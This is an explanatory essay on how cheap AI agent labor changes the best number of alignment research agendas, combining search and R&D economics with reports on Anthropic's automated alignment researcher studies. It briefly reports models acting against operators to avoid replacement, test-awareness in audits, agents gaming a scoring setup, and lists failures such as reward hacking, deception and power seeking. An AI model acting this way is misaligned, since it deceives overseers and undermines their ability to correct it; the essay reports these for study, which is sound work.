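# How cheap AI research labor changes the number of alignment agendas worth pursuing

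## Alignment agendas and the inputs that research needs

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what people intend, including systems that may come to know more than the people overseeing them. It is part of AI safety, the wider field that covers any technical work to prevent large unintended harm from future AI systems.

Alignment researchers work on different agendas, each a sustained line of research with its own assumptions, methods and idea of success. Every funder and team lead chooses, on purpose or not, between backing a few agendas and backing many. AI agents (programs that write code, run experiments and read papers with little supervision) change that choice by making some research inputs cheap while leaving the rest as scarce as before.

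Alignment agendas can rest on very different assumptions. Iterative alignment means adjusting a model by training it on judgments of its own output. According to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a yearly survey of the field, people who work this way tend to assume that alignment is easier than building capable systems, that a model will not succeed in deceiving its developers on its first attempt, and that training for wanted behaviour also removes unwanted behaviour. Control researchers instead assume that the model is misaligned and trying to get around its safeguards, and they look for monitoring and restrictions that still let people get useful work out of it.

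Interpretability researchers distrust behaviour as evidence, so they try to decode the algorithms inside a model to learn whether it reaches a good answer "for the right reason", as Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* puts it. Researchers on scalable oversight assume that human supervisors will make systematic mistakes once models know more than they do, and that models will learn to exploit those mistakes. Some of them try to repair the training signal with AI assistance. Others leave it flawed and study whether a strong model can generalise past the errors of a weak teacher.

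If a model can hide bad intentions without any practice, much of the evidence from iterative alignment loses its value, because such a model would also behave well in tests. Control would still be useful for as long as its safeguards hold. If models soon outgrow every safeguard, control stops working, but iterative alignment might still work.

Researchers call a field in this condition preparadigmatic. The idea comes from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who described a stage at which rival schools have not yet agreed on methods or on what counts as a solved problem. Alignment researchers have not agreed on either. Anthropic's researchers wrote that measurements of alignment in leading models focus on "relatively surface-level properties", which is enough for today's chatbots but not for systems that will work in settings nobody can foresee. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at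 Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that automated auditing is the company's best overall measure, though he calls it "very imperfect". In an audit, one AI agent receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to provoke the model under test into misbehaving. Another model then grades the exchange.

Leike also reports progress that counts as real success by the standards of iterative alignment. Anthropic's models of late 2025 scored as much more aligned than those of six months earlier, and training on simple data reduced one failure, in which models acted against their operators to avoid being replaced, to about zero. A control researcher would ask whether the models recognized that they were being tested. Leike's team removed a dataset that had made one model more test-aware, and the resulting model was both less test-aware and less misaligned. His best guess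 is that test-awareness plays a minor part, but he expects alignment to get much harder once models act in ways that people cannot follow.

Nobody has an exact count of active agendas, partly because the count depends on how they are divided. The Arb Research survey organises about 800 links. One heading, for work that treats the model as a black box, covers at least eight lines of research, including control, unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model) and steering a model's internal representations while it runs. Interpretability has a separate heading. The reviewers say they mostly capture work on problems clear enough to write a paper about, so the survey will cover early and strange ideas least.

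Breadth here means the number of different agendas that researchers pursue at once, weighted by how much their assumptions differ. A raw count would mislead, because two recipes for iterative alignment add little breadth if both fail whenever models can deceive. Pursuing control alongside iterative alignment adds a good deal. Depth is the effort that goes into one agenda, and it varies widely. The survey estimates that iterative alignment has the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff, while unlearning has between 10 and 50.

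### Few agendas or many

Concentrating research on fewer agendas avoids repeating start-up work. Before a new agenda yields anything, it needs datasets, code, test models and people who have learned to recognize a surprising result, and later projects in the same agenda reuse all of these. Tools can be reused too. Once Anthropic had released Petri, its auditing software, any group working on audits could build on it. Junior researchers learn by working next to someone who has watched similar projects fail, which they can't do when a dozen people are spread across a dozen agendas. Concentration also makes failures easier to interpret. In 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported negative results for sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a network's internal activity into readable parts, and made that work a lower priority. A smaller effort would have had trouble telling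 whether the idea was bad or had just been tried badly.

The same episode also supports spreading researchers across agendas. If everyone in the field had worked on sparse autoencoders, it would have had little else to turn to. Nobody knows which set of assumptions will hold for much more capable systems, so research based on several sets is useful in more of the possible outcomes. Returns to one agenda also diminish, because a team tends to run its cheapest and most informative experiments early. The five-hundredth person on iterative alignment probably adds less than the fiftieth on unlearning would, although some of the staffing for iterative alignment exists because it also improves products. There are also gaps that nobody has filled. Anthropic's researchers say they would like to see progress in many of the directions they recommend but lack the capacity to invest in them.

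Spreading research across many agendas looks better than concentrating on a few when starting a new agenda takes few resources, so the choice between them depends on what resources an agenda needs.

### Four inputs

*Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's November report on its own work, lists coding agents, data, human labor and compute as inputs to AI research. "Human labor" is too coarse a category for choosing between agendas, because agents can replace only some parts of it. A different set of four inputs is more useful for that choice.

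One project on Anthropic's list is to test whether a simple detector, trained on a model's internal activity, can flag when the model writes insecure code. The project needs four inputs. Literature labor is finding out what earlier groups tried and which of their detectors failed. Experiment labor is collecting examples, writing the training code, launching the runs and plotting the results. Compute is the processor time for the runs, which researchers count in GPU-hours (one hour on one of the specialised chips that train and run AI models). Judgment is deciding which questions to pursue, what to measure and whether to believe a result. If the team made its examples artificially, the hard decision is how much to worry that a detector that scores well on them may still miss the dangerous code a real model would write.

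In practice, a project can have plenty of one of these inputs and little of another. For its survey, Arb Research processed every alignment paper on the main preprint server and spent about two hours on each entry, but warned that its reviewers were not specialists in almost any of it. Arb supplied a lot of labor to review the literature but, by its own account, not much expert judgment on particular agendas. Compute also varies separately from the other inputs. Anthropic gave around 6% of its AI research compute to safety in one sample week of July 2026, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, and the company cautioned that safety research can take a lot of time without needing the processors used to train a leading model.

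Judgment also includes what researchers call taste, the ability to pick promising directions before results are in. People disagree about how scarce judgment and compute are. It is fairly clear, though, that AI agents have moved into the two kinds of labor first, because that work is easier to check.

Crisp tasks have clear criteria for success, such as whether code passes its tests or what share of known insecure examples a detector catches. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and experts may disagree about whether someone has done them well. Examples include deciding whether an experiment was worth running and whether a result means what its author thinks. Developers can train a model on crisp tasks by rewarding success, but on fuzzy tasks they must rely on human opinion, which is noisy, expensive and sometimes wrong in consistent ways. Leike writes that Anthropic made little progress on hard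 fuzzy tasks in 2025 despite working on them for a good part of a year, and he counts automated alignment research as one of them.

A single job can include both crisp and fuzzy work, however. A reader's comment under Leike's essay notes that an agent writing a new codebase makes dozens of fuzzy choices, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention, and that these are more than anyone can check. Leike argues that researchers can make parts of the field crisp. Teams already score several kinds of oversight research by how much of a performance gap a method closes, and they score control by testing it against automated attackers. For other areas, he suggests writing a marking scheme, training against it and refining it until it is hard to cheat. That may work, but someone still has to make the fuzzy decision of what the scheme should reward.

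### How much of the work AI already does

Leike's January 2026 essay gives the most direct account of alignment work. He writes that people on his team wrote most of their research code by hand at the start of 2025, and that Claude came to write almost all of it over the year. Claude could also run standard procedures mostly on its own, such as sampling from a model, evaluating it or fine-tuning it on examples, and it did the automated audits and most of the transcript reading. From Claude Sonnet 3.7 onwards, it passed the alignment team's interview on research brainstorming. All of this except the interview is research labor, and doing well in an interview is weak evidence that a candidate, human or AI, will choose good projects for a year. The account is one research leader's summary and includes no measurements. The closest thing to one is an informal poll in which alignment managers said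 they would rather give up 10 to 25% of their headcount than lose their AI tools.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported how much AI was involved in its research as a whole, using a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at "leads" or the level below, "collaborates", where AI does large chunks under close direction. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

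IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records of July 2026, sorted them into a tree of 542 nodes, and had Claude study how much AI took part in each. A separate Claude then assigned the levels, so Claude was rating its own involvement. The jump from 1% to 26% in the share of work Claude leads may also overstate how suddenly AI's role grew, since a task that moves from just below the "leads" line to just above it counts as a full gain.

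*Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier OpenAI report with the same main title, announced on 6 September that "according to our measurements" the company had an automated research intern. OpenAI uses the term for a system that works "under human direction" on clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take an experienced person a few days. People still set priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up or deploy.

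The November report makes that claim look more modest. Between March and October, the estimated rate at which agents finished tasks unaided rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. An intern who finishes about a third of day-long assignments without help can still be very useful, but the September definition depends heavily on the phrase "under human direction". The rates vary a lot by type of work: 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents are still weak at research judgment and planning experiments. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning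 that part of the gain may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate.

So far, AI has contributed less to research ideas than to research labor. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI's researchers on pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) credited every core idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released the same day as the November report, some described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The researchers on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

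All these figures come from companies that sell the systems. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. The main exception so far is an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risk, which spent eleven weeks looking at Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, mostly as an assistant to human researchers.

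METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is better evidence than a company's own index, but it has large gaps. METR discloses at the start of the report that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The benchmarks cover crisp tasks, meaning ones that are easy to check. METR also measured how fast models became more capable, and no comparable outside figure exists for alignment research. We can only infer that if agents speed up coding and experiments in capabilities research, they probably speed up the same work in alignment. The gain on fuzzy alignment tasks is unknown.

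Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI assistance doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities, and on 10 November the company declared that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based the declaration on what it expects from future models, while its newest released model was still below the threshold according to that model's safety documentation, dated a day earlier.

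The laboratories describe partial automation, in which AI does much of the research labor and people still supply most of the judgment. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's agents worked more hours than its people for the first time in March 2026. Those agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. An idle agent costs little, but a laboratory whose agents are mostly waiting gains little by starting more of them unless it also finds someone to answer them.

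## A model of how cheaper labor changes the best number of agendas

Whether surplus research labor lets a laboratory pursue more agendas depends on the laboratory's other inputs. A simple model of this has two steps. Step 1 counts how many agendas a laboratory can run, and step 2 determines which agendas are worth testing. All the numbers in the model are illustrative and don't describe any real laboratory.

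### Step 1: how many agendas can run

In this model, each agenda needs a fixed amount of labor, judgment and compute before anyone can tell whether it deserves more. Dividing the laboratory's supply of each input by the amount one agenda needs gives the number of agendas that input can support. The smallest of these numbers is how many agendas the laboratory can run. The input that runs out first is called the binding input. Labor includes both literature work and experiments, because agents do both.

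Suppose a laboratory has 60,000 hours of research labor, 9,000 hours of judgment and 400,000 GPU-hours a year. If each agenda needs 6,000 hours of labor, 600 hours of judgment and 20,000 GPU-hours, the laboratory has enough labor for 10 agendas, enough judgment for 15 and enough compute for 20. It runs 10 and leaves a third of its judgment and half of its compute unused.

If AI agents cut the labor that an agenda needs to a tenth, or 600 hours, there is enough labor for 100 agendas. The laboratory can still run only 15, because 15 agendas use up all the judgment. A cut of one third, to 4,000 hours, would already have allowed 15 agendas, so the rest of the reduction doesn't add any.

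Agents also produce more results for people to check. If the extra checking doubles the judgment that each agenda needs, to 1,200 hours, the laboratory can run only 7 agendas, fewer than before the agents arrived. Cheap labor increases the number of agendas only if the judgment each one needs stays below 900 hours, which is 50% more than before.

| Case | Enough labor for | Enough judgment for | Enough compute for | Agendas that run |
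|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI agents | 10 | 15 | 20 | 10 |
| Labor need falls tenfold | 100 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| Labor need falls tenfold, judgment need doubles | 100 | 7.5 | 20 | 7 |

A laboratory could avoid the drop to 7 by having its agents produce only as much as people did before, which would leave no extra output to check. The drop is therefore partly a choice of depth over breadth. But each agenda might need more judgment even at the same output, because people learn where an experiment is fragile while writing its code and would have to find that out separately if they received only the finished result.

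The model in *AI and the research assistant* (Fourie 2026) also gives reason to expect researchers to choose the larger output. In it, a team decides how wide to make a study, for instance how many datasets to assemble and how many variations to run, and widens the study when routine work gets cheaper. The cost of judgment grows with the square of the study's scope, so a team of the same size doubles that cost by widening the study about 40%. Widening it by 22% raises the cost by half, which is the break-even point in the example.

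The square is an assumption, but Fourie has data on the widening. He compared economics working papers by the same researcher. Papers with disclosed AI use credited 0.548 more research assistants than the researcher's other papers and were about a tenth longer, mostly in the appendices. Papers without a disclosure credited an average of 0.83 assistants. The whole difference in assistants came from papers that used AI for work such as coding and data preparation. But disclosure is voluntary, and teams that keep fuller records may mention both their software and their assistants more often. Fourie's count of credited assistants also doesn't measure hours or judgment.

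Checking can also become harder across a whole field. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models a field in which authors write more papers as writing gets easier, but readers have no more attention for verifying them, so they choose what to check by reputation. If the same happens in alignment research, an unknown group will have trouble getting anyone to check its new agenda, even if the group can run it cheaply.

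The supply of judgment may shrink as well. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) models peer review, in which researchers choose how much reviewing to do. In the model, once research production becomes cheap enough, reviewer capacity and verified knowledge stay level at best and can fall, even if editors make the best possible decisions. Laboratories pay their staff, so unlike journals, they can require people to review. Still, if the laboratory in the example lost a fifth of its judgment hours while each agenda needed twice as many hours, it would run 6 agendas.

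Step 1 also treats labor and judgment as separate supplies, although the same people often provide both. At 15 agendas, the laboratory uses 9,000 of its 60,000 labor hours. If people who used to write code can spend 3,000 of the spare hours judging results as well as the senior staff do, there is enough judgment for 20 agendas and compute becomes the limiting input. Even if each agenda needs twice as much judgment, transferring 15,000 hours would be enough for 20 agendas.

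Whether junior researchers can make that move is probably the most important unknown in step 1. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is pessimistic, arguing that growth comes to be limited by people's capacity to verify what machines produce, and that automation also removes the apprenticeships through which people acquire that capacity. A laboratory could then gain judgment hours for a few years by promoting its current juniors, but run short later because it has trained no new ones.

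Taking the smallest ratio assumes that extra labor can never make up for missing judgment. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, uses a more general formula in which research consists of many tasks and a parameter sets how much a weak task holds back the rest. The strict minimum is the extreme case of this formula. The research team in Jones's model also has a budget instead of fixed supplies, so it can use the money it saves by automating tasks to pay for more human work.

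Suppose that machines do half of the tasks in Jones's formula and are initially as cost-effective as people. If machines become ten times as productive, progress per dollar rises about 1.8-fold under the strict minimum and about 2.3-fold under a milder bottleneck (a parameter value of −1). Infinitely productive machines would raise it only twofold and fourfold, respectively. These gains are larger than in the fixed-supply example because the team can buy more of what it lacks. Jones's case better describes a laboratory that can hire good judges of research quickly. In alignment, where few people have watched an agenda succeed or fail, fixed supplies are probably the better short-run assumption.

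### Step 2: which agendas are worth testing

A laboratory that can run 15 agendas may not have 15 worth funding. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves a general version of this problem. A searcher called Pandora faces a set of closed boxes, each holding a prize of unknown size. For each box, she knows the odds of each prize size and the price of opening it. She opens boxes one at a time, can stop at any time, and keeps only the best prize she has found.

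Weitzman gives each box a reservation price, also called a reservation value. It is the guaranteed prize that would leave Pandora indifferent between taking it and paying to open the box. She should open the closed box with the highest reservation price next, and stop once she holds a prize that exceeds the reservation price of every closed box. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of later work, emphasises that a box's reservation price depends only on its own odds and cost. A funder could therefore score a newly proposed agenda without rescoring the others.

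Suppose an agenda yields V with probability p and nothing otherwise, and testing it costs c. If Pandora already holds a sure prize z, the test gives her a chance p of gaining V − z. She is indifferent between testing and stopping when p(V − z) = c, so the agenda's value is z = V − c/p.

If an agenda has V = 100 and p = 0.05 and a test costs 6, the formula gives a reservation value of 100 − 120 = −20. Weitzman states the formula only for cases where the expected payoff exceeds the cost. Here the expected payoff is 5, so his full equation applies, and it gives −1. Both values are below the 0 that Pandora gets for doing nothing, so she never tests this agenda. If AI agents cut the cost to 1, the reservation value rises to 80, and the test is worth running unless she already holds something worth at least 80.

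People still have to decide whether the test succeeded. If their time adds 2 to the cost, the reservation value drops to 40. The agenda is still worth testing, but it now ranks below any agenda with a reservation value between 40 and 80. Adding 4 or more would eliminate the gain from cheap labor.

Cheaper tests mostly add agendas that are unlikely to succeed. With V at 100, a test that costs 6 is worth running only if the agenda has more than a 6% chance of success. At a cost of 3 the minimum chance is 3%, and at a cost of 1 it is 1%. The number of agendas worth testing therefore grows by the number whose chances fall between the new minimum and the old one. If nearly every proposed agenda is either quite promising or hopeless, cheap labor adds few.

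Falling test costs can also change which agenda should go first. For example, a fairly safe agenda might pay 100 with probability 0.5, while a long shot pays 200 with probability 0.1. When a test costs 15, the safe agenda has a reservation value of 70 and the long shot has 50. When a test costs 3, the values are 94 and 170, so the long shot should go first. As the cost of a test approaches zero, each agenda's reservation value approaches its payoff V, so the order depends more on the size of the payoff than on the probability of success.

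Weitzman's own example is counterintuitive in the same direction. A company can develop one technology that will save it 100 or 55 with equal probability, or another that will save it 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The risky technology costs more to develop, takes longer, and is worth far less on its own, 19.7 compared with 55.5. The company should still develop it first if it can develop the other afterward, because a big success would end the search. The gain is small, 56.3 compared with 55.9, but the order matters when the number of tests is limited. If the company can develop only one technology, it should pick the safe one.

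Weitzman warns that his rule does not determine which boxes to open when Pandora may open only some of them. A laboratory with room for two agendas should lean towards solid ones, while one with room for 15 can start with risky ones. So a shortage of judgment affects the kind of agendas a laboratory pursues as well as their number.

Venture capital offers a precedent for step 2. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) studied how investors responded when starting a business became cheaper. They moved towards an approach the study calls "spray and pray". They backed more startups, partly by judging each one less closely, gave each a little money and limited oversight, and abandoned more of them after an early experiment. A laboratory could do the same with alignment agendas, but these have no customers to give early signs of failure,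 as startups do.

### How much to invest in an agenda after the test

Opening one of Weitzman's boxes reveals everything in it at once, but research projects usually need more work after a promising pilot. *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (Duede, Gross and colleagues, 2026) models this later work. A researcher first spends a fixed time on discovery and learns how valuable a project is, then either drops it or develops it for as long as another month on it yields more than a month spent elsewhere.

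In a simplified case, suppose that a pilot takes six months and shows whether an agenda is worth 30, 60 or 120, which are equally likely, and that developing an agenda takes another twelve months. The team gains the most value per month by developing the agendas worth 60 or 120 and dropping the rest. If agents shorten the pilot to one month and development still takes twelve, the team gains the most by developing only the agendas worth 120. The share of piloted agendas it develops falls from two thirds to one third, but the number it develops rises from 0.57 to 0.8 a year because it pilots 2.4 agendas a year instead of 0.86.

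In the full model, researchers also choose how thoroughly to develop each project. When pilots get faster, researchers develop each one less thoroughly because their time is worth more elsewhere. When AI speeds up follow-up work, such as extra experiments to rule out other explanations, Duede and colleagues find that researchers develop each project more thoroughly. Cheap labor could therefore increase or reduce depth, depending on which stage it shortens. The model assumes that AI saves time without adding errors, so it leaves out the work of checking AI's output.

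### Testing several approaches at once

Pandora opens one box at a time, which is too slow if the answer is urgent. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a RAND memorandum, Nelson (1959) favoured developing competing designs in parallel during the early, cheap stages of a programme. The case is strongest when the advance sought is large, when nobody knows which approach is best, and when prototypes cost little compared with the finished system.

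He published the argument in 1961 with an example about fighter aircraft, which Scherer (2011) retells in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 0.4 probability of being a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish, and a 0.6 probability of being a poor one, which needs another $100 million and 50 months. After the test flights, the Air Force finishes only one aircraft, choosing a good design if it has one.

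With one prototype, the expected cost is $90 million and the expected time is 58 months. With two, these fall to $88 million and 50.8 months, because the second prototype improves the odds of avoiding the expensive design. Further prototypes save time but add cost. If a month of delay costs $1 million, the best number is three.

In Nelson's example, cheaper labor means cheaper prototypes. If a prototype cost $1 million instead of $10 million, the best number to build would rise from three to seven. A tenfold fall in cost only roughly doubles the number, because by the seventh prototype the Air Force almost certainly has a good one already. If each $1 million prototype also took $4 million of expert time to evaluate, the best number would be four.

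The argument for selecting late is that early rankings tend to be poor. Scherer describes how US officials in the Second World War initially backed five methods of producing material for an atomic bomb. Their ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were one of the two favourites in December 1941, but by November 1942 officials had cancelled the centrifuge plant because the method had proved intractable. If they had chosen a single method in 1941, they might have chosen centrifuges.

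Scherer also objects that Nelson compared parallel prototypes only with a single prototype. The Air Force could instead build one prototype, drop it if the design is poor, and try another, up to three times. That strategy costs $80.4 million on average, less than any of the parallel ones, but takes 65.7 months. Parallel work is faster, and how much that matters in alignment depends on how soon very capable systems arrive, so people who expect them within a few years have more reason to test agendas side by side.

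### The chance that at least one agenda works

If each of n agendas succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.05, the 10 agendas that the laboratory could run before it had AI agents give a 40% chance of at least one success. Fifteen agendas give 54%, and 7 give 30%. If labor were the only input, the laboratory could run 100 agendas and would have a 99% chance.

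Each added agenda raises the chance of at least one success by less than the one before it. The first adds five percentage points and the sixteenth adds 2.3. Suppose the first success is worth 100 and later ones add nothing. If a test costs 1, the laboratory should run 32 agendas. If the test costs 3 because of the extra judgment, it should run 10. At a cost of 6, it should run no agendas with a chance of success this low.

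In step 1, the laboratory had enough judgment for 15 agendas when judgment per agenda stayed the same, and 7 when it doubled. It would want to run 32 and 10, so the supply of judgment sets the limit in both cases. The expected gain after costs is about 39 for the 15 agendas and about 9 for the 7. Testing one agenda at a time and stopping at the first success would raise these gains to 43 and 12. The laboratory gives up the difference to get all the answers at once.

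A laboratory can also test agendas in rounds and stop after the first success. At p = 0.05, a single round needs 59 agendas for a 95% chance of at least one success. In an example with the same odds and target, Scherer found that the cheapest six-round plan started with 6 projects and rose to 17 in the last round, for a total of 60 if every round was run. In his other calculations, most of the saving came from moving from one round to two, so a laboratory would not need an elaborate schedule.

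### What the model assumes

The formula for n agendas holds only if the agendas succeed or fail independently. If 15 agendas all relied on the same false assumption, they would all fail. If they always succeeded or failed together, the chance of a success would be 5%, the same as for one agenda. Weitzman's simple ranking also fails when outcomes are linked. He thought it plausible that Pandora should favour a box that would help her predict what is in the others, but he saw no easy rule for this. *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2023) describes an earlier method for linked boxes that is much more complicated and only approximates the best search. Scherer notes that a single organisation running many trials may favour certain broad technical approaches, which reduces the benefit of each additional trial.

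The model also assumes that people can recognise success. Pandora sees exactly what is in an open box, and a test pilot can tell whether an aircraft flies well. But an alignment agenda can look successful on today's models and still fail on more capable ones. A lab that runs more tests will get more of these false positives.

A third assumption, that one success is enough, fits the search for a way to make bomb material better than it fits alignment. In alignment, a second success can still help, since control could limit the damage if iterative alignment fails. Scherer examined a case where several successes add value, comparing research to throwing darts at a board of 100 payoffs. Most payoffs were small, a few were very large, and hitting the same one twice earned nothing extra. At $8,000 a throw, about 20 throws gave the best average result. At $4,000 or less, the best number was at least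 100. These numbers are noisy because a few huge payoffs dominate the averages. Even so, the best number of attempts rose much more steeply as costs fell than it does when only the first success counts.

Some agendas also produce benefits during the search. Weitzman notes that a cheap, low-risk project can be worth starting first for its modest interim rewards, even if it is unlikely to be the final choice. Iterative alignment may be one, since it improves products already in use.

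Finally, the example assumes that the labor needed falls by the same factor for every agenda. If agents speed up some agendas much more than others, a laboratory that follows reservation values will move towards those agendas, whether or not they are the most important. Ewens and colleagues found a similar shift among startups. Innovations that investors could test quickly and cheaply became more common, while complex technologies, whose early experiments cost more and reveal less, made up a smaller share.

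## Experiments with AI agents doing alignment research

In two 2026 studies, Anthropic had AI agents work on alignment problems with little human help. The agents, which Anthropic calls automated alignment researchers (AARs), proposed methods, ran the experiments and analysed the results themselves. Both studies used outcome-gradable problems, meaning software can score success automatically. The studies provide actual costs for a test, as defined in the model above, and measure whether agents working in parallel explore different ideas or converge on the same one.

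### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents a problem from scalable oversight. A weak model labels training examples, getting many of them wrong, and the agents have to train a stronger model on those labels to outperform the weak one. The weak model stands in for human supervisors, and the stronger one for the AI systems they oversee. In the main experiment, the models judged which of two chat responses was better. Both models were small and open (0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters), so each training run took less than two hours.

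Wen and colleagues scored each method by its performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the strong model reaches after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best possible score is 80%. A student that learns from the teacher's labels and reaches 70% has recovered half the gap, a PGR of 0.5. A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

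Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had its own isolated workspace, and they shared a forum for findings, a code store and a server that returned scores. After five days and 800 agent-hours, their best method reached 0.97. Their work cost about $18,000 in compute and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

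The comparison favors the agents. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, the agents had about seven times as many hours, and they also started with the researchers' code. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could pick whichever ones happened to score well on the test data. Some also gamed the scoring in ways the researchers hadn't predicted. Even after allowing generously for these advantages, the agents' 0.97 is far above the researchers' 0.23, and the agents did well in several research directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

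Several quite different methods worked. One searched the strong model's internals, without labels, for a signal that separates good answers from bad ones, and gave more weight to examples where that signal agreed with the teacher (0.93). Another kept only the examples whose labels matched those of similar examples (0.75). A third trained first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about (0.68).

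The best method also worked on other tasks, though less consistently. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that it had a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. A second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which are much weaker for code.

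Wen and colleagues adapted one method to Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, using Anthropic's own training systems, and it gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both describe this as a trial of the agents' best method. Wen and colleagues say the method they tried had scored 0.78, so nobody has reported whether the best one, which scored 0.97, would transfer. They suspect that they extracted the model's preferences too crudely, since they tried only one simple way of asking which response it preferred. They also warn that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and datasets the agents used.

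### Giving each agent a different start

Wen and colleagues ran the experiment with two teams of nine agents. In the directed team, each agent received a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. The undirected team received none. The directed team improved faster and finished higher. Anthropic puts the undirected team at almost three times the human baseline, which would be a PGR somewhat below 0.69.

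To see why, they measured the diversity of ideas. Claude sorted every idea into one of eleven families, such as self-training (a model learning from its own predictions), data filtering, or combining several models. At each step they calculated the Shannon entropy of the families in use:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. If all nine agents work on the same family, the entropy is 0 bits. If five work on one family and four on another, it is about 1 bit. If each works on a different family, it is about 3.2 bits.

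Entropy soon collapsed in the undirected team, as the agents settled on self-training and a few other families of methods, but it did not collapse in the directed team. The study has only one team of each kind, and its uncertainty bands come from resampling agents within a team, so they don't measure how much two undirected teams would differ by chance.

More detailed guidance made results worse in smaller trials during development. When Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, most again leaned towards self-training, and many that sounded principled did not work. A fixed workflow also hurt, because agents rushed into full training runs when a small experiment could have shown that an idea rested on a false premise. Wen and colleagues report these patterns from their development logs and did not confirm them at full scale.

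### Ten alignment failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner moved from one problem to ten in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Their agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, each tried to train a bad behaviour out of a small open model. This is close to the iterative alignment that laboratories already practise.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of the gap the best method closed |
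|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes about them | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information wrongly | 57% |
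| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% |

In each run, four "librarian" agents first searched the web and wrote up earlier methods as short recipes in a shared survey. Five AARs then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In every round, an AAR read the survey and a leaderboard of all methods so far, chose an idea and described it in a short paper before testing it. Another AI model checked that the AAR's code used no test data and did not copy behaviour from a stronger model. The AAR then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the outcome.

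The score resembles PGR, since it measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method closes. But each failure had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined them with a geometric mean, which lowers the score when results are uneven. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third scores 40%, compared with 57% under a simple average. A method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark scores zero.

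They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. This check was loose. Instruction-following scores dropped for all ten winning methods, by about 10 to 12 points in five cases, but the test sets were too small to distinguish drops of that size from noise.

On all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In audits with Petri, the trained models did better on almost every failure. These checks are much stronger evidence than scores on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve on.

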